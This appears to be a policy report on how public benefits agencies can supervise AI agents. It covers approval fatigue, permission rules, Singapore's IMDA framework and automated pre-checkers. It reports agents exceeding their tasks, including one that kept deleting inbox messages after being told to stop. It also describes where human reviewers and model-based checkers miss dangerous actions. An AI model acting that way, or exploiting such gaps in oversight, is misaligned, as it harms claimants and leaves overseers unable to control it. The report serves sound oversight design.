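Caseworkers could decide in advance which of an agent's actions need their approval. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested such rules with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. One group approved each action, and another relied on an automated reviewer. The third group set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending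 money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the people who used them blocked about 20 percentage points fewer of the unwanted actions than those who reviewed each action individually. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision. They often agreed when the prompts came, and 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through had a person's approval. Fewer prompts alone evidently do not make people more careful. An agency should therefore settle the clearest prohibitions centrally instead of leaving each caseworker to decide on them under pressure.

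Reviewing an action afterwards is suitable when someone can undo it before it causes harm. The head of AI at the US Social Security Administration advises agencies to sample agents' work in live use because agents can do unexpected things, according to MeriTalk's *SSA AI Chief*. In the invented agency, full reviews of the 80 most serious actions and a sample of 20 other cases would take all 20 spare hours. The agency should start with fewer than 500 cases so that reviewers have some spare time if a week goes badly.

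### Anthropic's evidence on approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering one request after another. The largest set of figures on it comes from Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs computer programs. In August 2026 the company announced that an automated checker would replace most approval prompts by default for many customers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests for individual actions but rejected 39% of the agent's plans.

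These two figures suggest that people think harder about plans, but they are weak evidence that people catch more errors in them. Most individual commands are probably safe, so even an attentive user would approve nearly all of them. A user may also reject a good plan because she prefers another way to write the program.

The company's experiment is more informative. It hired 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. During each session, the company replaced one ordinary prompt with a clearly dangerous command, changing only the text on the screen so that approving it did no damage. The testers rejected the command in 143 cases (13.6%). The automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands.

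Adding the testers to the checker would have stopped only six more commands, 943 instead of 937. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the checker blocked, but only about 5% of the 116 that it let through. A second check adds most when its errors are independent of the first's, and here the commands that the software missed were also more likely to get past people.

The testers' catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. At 30 seconds a prompt, the invented agency's caseworkers would reach 50 prompts in 25 minutes. But fatigue may not explain the whole difference, because people who answered 50 prompts may have differed from the others, for example by working faster.

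The other results also warrant caution. Anthropic was promoting the checker that performed so well. The testers worked in an artificial environment, with none of their own projects at risk. The published results omit how often each side blocked harmless commands, which matters because a checker can catch more dangerous commands simply by blocking more of all commands.

The company also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% with the checker. Users chose which mode to work in, so the difference may partly reflect who used each mode and for what. The comparison also relied on a model to grade the harm. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

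Other research supports the finding that people tire of prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, actions had gone ahead under automatic approval. Some users had switched off the prompts because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds in a session. *Let the Agent Do It?* argues that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than trust. An agency should therefore not stop requiring approval for a type of action merely because its officials have always approved it.

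Experience may also change how people supervise agents. The *Singapore Consensus* cites earlier measurements by Anthropic in which experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted the agent more often. This way of supervising can work for a programmer who is watching the screen, but a caseworker on the telephone with a claimant is less likely to notice that she should interrupt.

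### What transfers to trained officials

A benefits official should have some advantages over a paid tester. She knows the rules, has a legal duty to apply them and may have to answer for a mistake. The case also concerns a real person, and a letter in plain language is easier to understand than a computer command.

However, neither duty nor expertise is a reliable protection, as the German tax officials showed when they checked randomly selected cases only superficially. Officials also approve requests over years rather than in a single session, usually alongside other work.

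Errors in benefit decisions may also be harder to recognise. The testers missed commands that were obviously dangerous, but a reviewer cannot tell an unjustified stop to a benefit from a justified one without opening the file.

The 13.6% figure therefore can't replace a catch rate measured in a benefits office, which could be much higher or lower. The decline during a session seems more likely to carry over to a benefits office, though its size may differ. An agency can test for it by placing cases with planted errors at random points in its caseworkers' sessions. If they catch 60 of 100 errors early on and 45 of 100 later, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 1 to 29 percentage points, so detecting a smaller decline would need a larger test.

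### Requests that show the consequences

Officials can sensibly approve an action only if the request explains what the action will do. Approval prompts for programmers often show the command but not its effect, according to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. A benefits system could easily have the same problem if its requests showed only a case number and a payment code.

Hossain and colleagues tested how much it helps to give reviewers better information. They divided 80 unpaid volunteers among four designs, and each decided on 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

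| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of their combined effect | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

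Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The statement of combined effect may have helped further, but the study was too small to confirm this. After adjustment, its advantage over the plain log was about 8 percentage points, with an interval from 20 points better to 4 points worse. When the violation depended on a link across several steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each design.

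Half of the requests were unsafe, so the volunteers had far more reason to look for problems than most officials do. The better design also took twice as long to review as a short description. With that design, reviewing the invented agency's 6,000 requests would take about 55 hours a week instead of 27, so an agency can use informative requests only if it sends reviewers fewer of them.

In the example of the five deductions, a useful request would state that this is the fifth deduction of the month and that together they reduce the payment by 200 euros. It should also state whether the agency can reverse the action, as *Let the Agent Do It?* proposes. These facts should come from the system's own records. In the design by Hossain and colleagues, a separate program records what the agent does and never relies on the agent's account. Otherwise, an agent that has misunderstood the case could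 mislead the official with a clear and reassuring summary.

### Checkpoints and audits in Singapore's framework

IMDA published version 1.5 of its framework on 20 May 2026 and updated it on 5 June. The framework gives organisations guidance on agents, and it recommends human approval at these checkpoints:

- actions with high stakes, such as changes to sensitive data or final decisions in high-risk fields
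- irreversible actions, such as payments, permanent deletions and messages
- unusual behaviour, such as access to a database outside the agent's task
- limits that users set themselves, such as purchases above a certain amount

Approval requests should be short and make the risk clear. For high-risk actions, the organisation can require reviewers to justify both approvals and rejections in writing. This avoids the imbalance that discouraged overrides in Poland.

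A checkpoint is useful only if the agent cannot skip it. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her inbox and did not stop when she told it to. IMDA therefore prefers controls in the surrounding system to instructions in the agent's prompt. In a benefits office, the payment system should refuse to stop a payment without an official's approval.

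The framework also recommends regular audits of reviewers. Organisations can track how often reviewers reject or change an action, how quickly they respond, and whether anyone's decisions differ sharply from the rest. The framework treats a low override rate as a possible sign of rubber-stamping, but the rate is a poor guide by itself. Fast responses are not always careless either, since the volunteers who saw a statement of combined effect were quicker than those who read a log and still approved fewer unsafe requests. An official who rejects far more actions than her colleagues may be careless, or she may be the only one who opens the files. An agency can use these measures to decide what to investigate, but it still needs seeded cases to find out what reviewers miss.

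The framework suggests denying an action by default if the approver cannot be reached. This protects someone whose benefit an agent proposes to stop, but not a claimant who needs an emergency payment, so a public agency needs a different default for each type of case.

In one of the framework's case studies, Dayos, an automation company, scored each type of request to its computer help desk by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, on its own, and some of these are checked every two weeks. Another 30% need an engineer's approval, and the agent does not touch the remaining 10%, such as security changes. A benefits agency would probably put a much larger share of its work in the stricter groups. But asking whether a person could realistically review each step is worth copying, because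 an agency would then count a shortage of reviewers against automation before launch.

In October 2026 a Singaporean minister said the government was reviewing how to adapt its frameworks to more autonomous agents, according to The Business Times' *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*. A week later IMDA released a kit for testing agents. According to CNA's *Singapore forms task force to strengthen defences against AI-enabled cyber threats*, the kit calls for testing an agent's whole series of actions as well as its final output.

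### Oversight saturation

The Gradient Institute's report on multi-agent systems calls it "oversight saturation" when agents act faster, and in greater numbers, than people can supervise. Reid and colleagues attribute the harm to automation bias and approval fatigue, which may lead some reviewers to stop paying attention altogether, and to a gradual loss of skills.

Review can become saturated long before anyone notices a failure. If the invented agency tried to approve all 6,000 actions within its 20 spare hours, caseworkers would have 12 seconds for each. A second agent with the same workload would cut that to six seconds, but the records would still show an official's approval for every action.

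The most direct remedy is to limit each reviewer's workload, with an automatic pause when requests exceed the limit. Reid and colleagues also recommend giving reviewers the power to stop an agent, withdraw its access to tools and reverse its actions. People should make some decisions entirely themselves so that they keep their skills. The invented agency could have caseworkers handle 25 of the 500 cases from start to finish, which would also show what the work involves when no agent prepares it.

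When several agents work on a case, there may be no single log of everything that happened. The report therefore suggests giving reviewers finished cases and asking them to reconstruct what happened, why, and where someone could have intervened. If experienced caseworkers cannot do this with plenty of time, they are unlikely to manage it when responding to an approval prompt.

### How public agencies use agents

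GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, is a well-documented early user of AI agents. It gave its staff two coding agents in October 2025 and added Claude Code in April 2026, according to IMDA. In the first phase, only GovTech employees could use the agents, only on less critical systems, and the agents could not connect to outside tools. At that time, Claude Code by default requested approval before it ran commands or changed files, so unless GovTech changed this setting, the individual developer decided whether to approve each action. GovTech's limits on access also kept any error the developer missed from spreading far.

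An example closer to benefits work is a set of AI tools that Nava Labs developed through pilots with government agencies and community organisations in states such as California and Texas. ExecutiveBiz's *Nava Labs Releases Open-Source AI Toolkit to Support Public Benefits Caseworkers* describes an agent that fills in benefit applications from information already on file. A caseworker then validates the form, approving the result of many small steps at once, and can check it with the client. The toolkit's developers report that caseworkers using its chatbot made about 40% more accurate decisions in one evaluation, but this does not show that caseworkers catch the agent's mistakes on forms.

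Officials reviewing a form completed by an AI agent may need to check for unnecessary personal details as well as errors. Google and Singaporean agencies tested an agent that helps people apply for social assistance, and in a significant number of cases it included personal details that the application did not need. Those details could all be true, so an official who checks only for false statements would approve the form and disclose more about the claimant than necessary.

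Some American officials want people to approve fewer of the actions that agents take. The US Department of Transportation is considering agents that request documents from trucking companies without a person's involvement, according to FedScoop's *DOT considers taking humans out of the AI loop*. One of its units carries out about 500,000 inspections a year, and its technology chief argued at a conference that keeping people involved will always limit the pace. Officials from other agencies said at the same conference that they would keep people involved. A request for documents is a small step, but it could have serious consequences if a company that does not reply in time loses its permission to operate.

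*Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports an IT official's view that the Department of Agriculture can no longer sustain human involvement because of staff cuts. A shortage of reviewers makes approvals unreliable without making the agent's actions any safer. An agency in this position could still give the agent fewer powers.

### Automated pre-checking

An automated pre-check is a program that examines an agent's proposed action and allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead at once, and so do edits within the user's own project. A language model checks the rest, first with a quick filter that errs towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, the model checks it again with more reasoning. A person has to step in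 after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

In an early test, the checker blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user authorised. With so few cases, the 95% interval for that rate runs from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that the company examined, the checker detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to.

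Suppose the invented agency had a checker with the same error rates, and 60 of its agent's 6,000 weekly actions were harmful. The checker would block about 50 of the harmful actions and 24 harmless ones. Caseworkers could give all 74 a full 12-minute review in about 15 hours, instead of spending 50 hours on prompts, but ten harmful actions would go through without human review. If caseworkers reviewed every action themselves, 33 harmful actions would go through if they caught 45% of them, as the volunteers with short descriptions did, and six would if they caught 90%. This fits Anthropic's advice that the checker does not replace careful human review of high-stakes systems.

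A benefits agency should not expect the same error rates, because the checker looks for a different kind of mistake. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the documents the agent read. Withholding these keeps the agent from persuading the checker and makes it harder for instructions hidden in a document to reach it. But the checker also cannot discover that the agent counted a month's wages twice, because the command to stop the payment is the same whether or not the wages were counted correctly. A checker for benefits would need access to the payslip, which would expose it to some of the risks that the original design avoids.

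The model that checks the agent's actions may also make the same errors as the agent, a risk that Reid and colleagues raise for language models used as judges. Using a model from another supplier may reduce these shared errors, and fixed rules can reduce them further for some harms. For example, a rule can block any deduction that would leave a household below a set income without relying on a model to interpret the case, although it will still fail if the income record is wrong.

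A checker, however accurate, does not supply the human judgement that the law may require. If it allows an agent to refuse a claim and no official examines the refusal, software has made the whole decision. European and British regulators look for a person who considers the case itself and has the authority to change the result. The agency can reasonably let a checker decide whether an agent may open a file or draft a letter. For a refusal or a stop, the checker can block obvious mistakes early, but an official still has to make or review the decision. The agency should hide the checker's verdict from the official until she has recorded her own, because it could sway her just as the agent's answer can.
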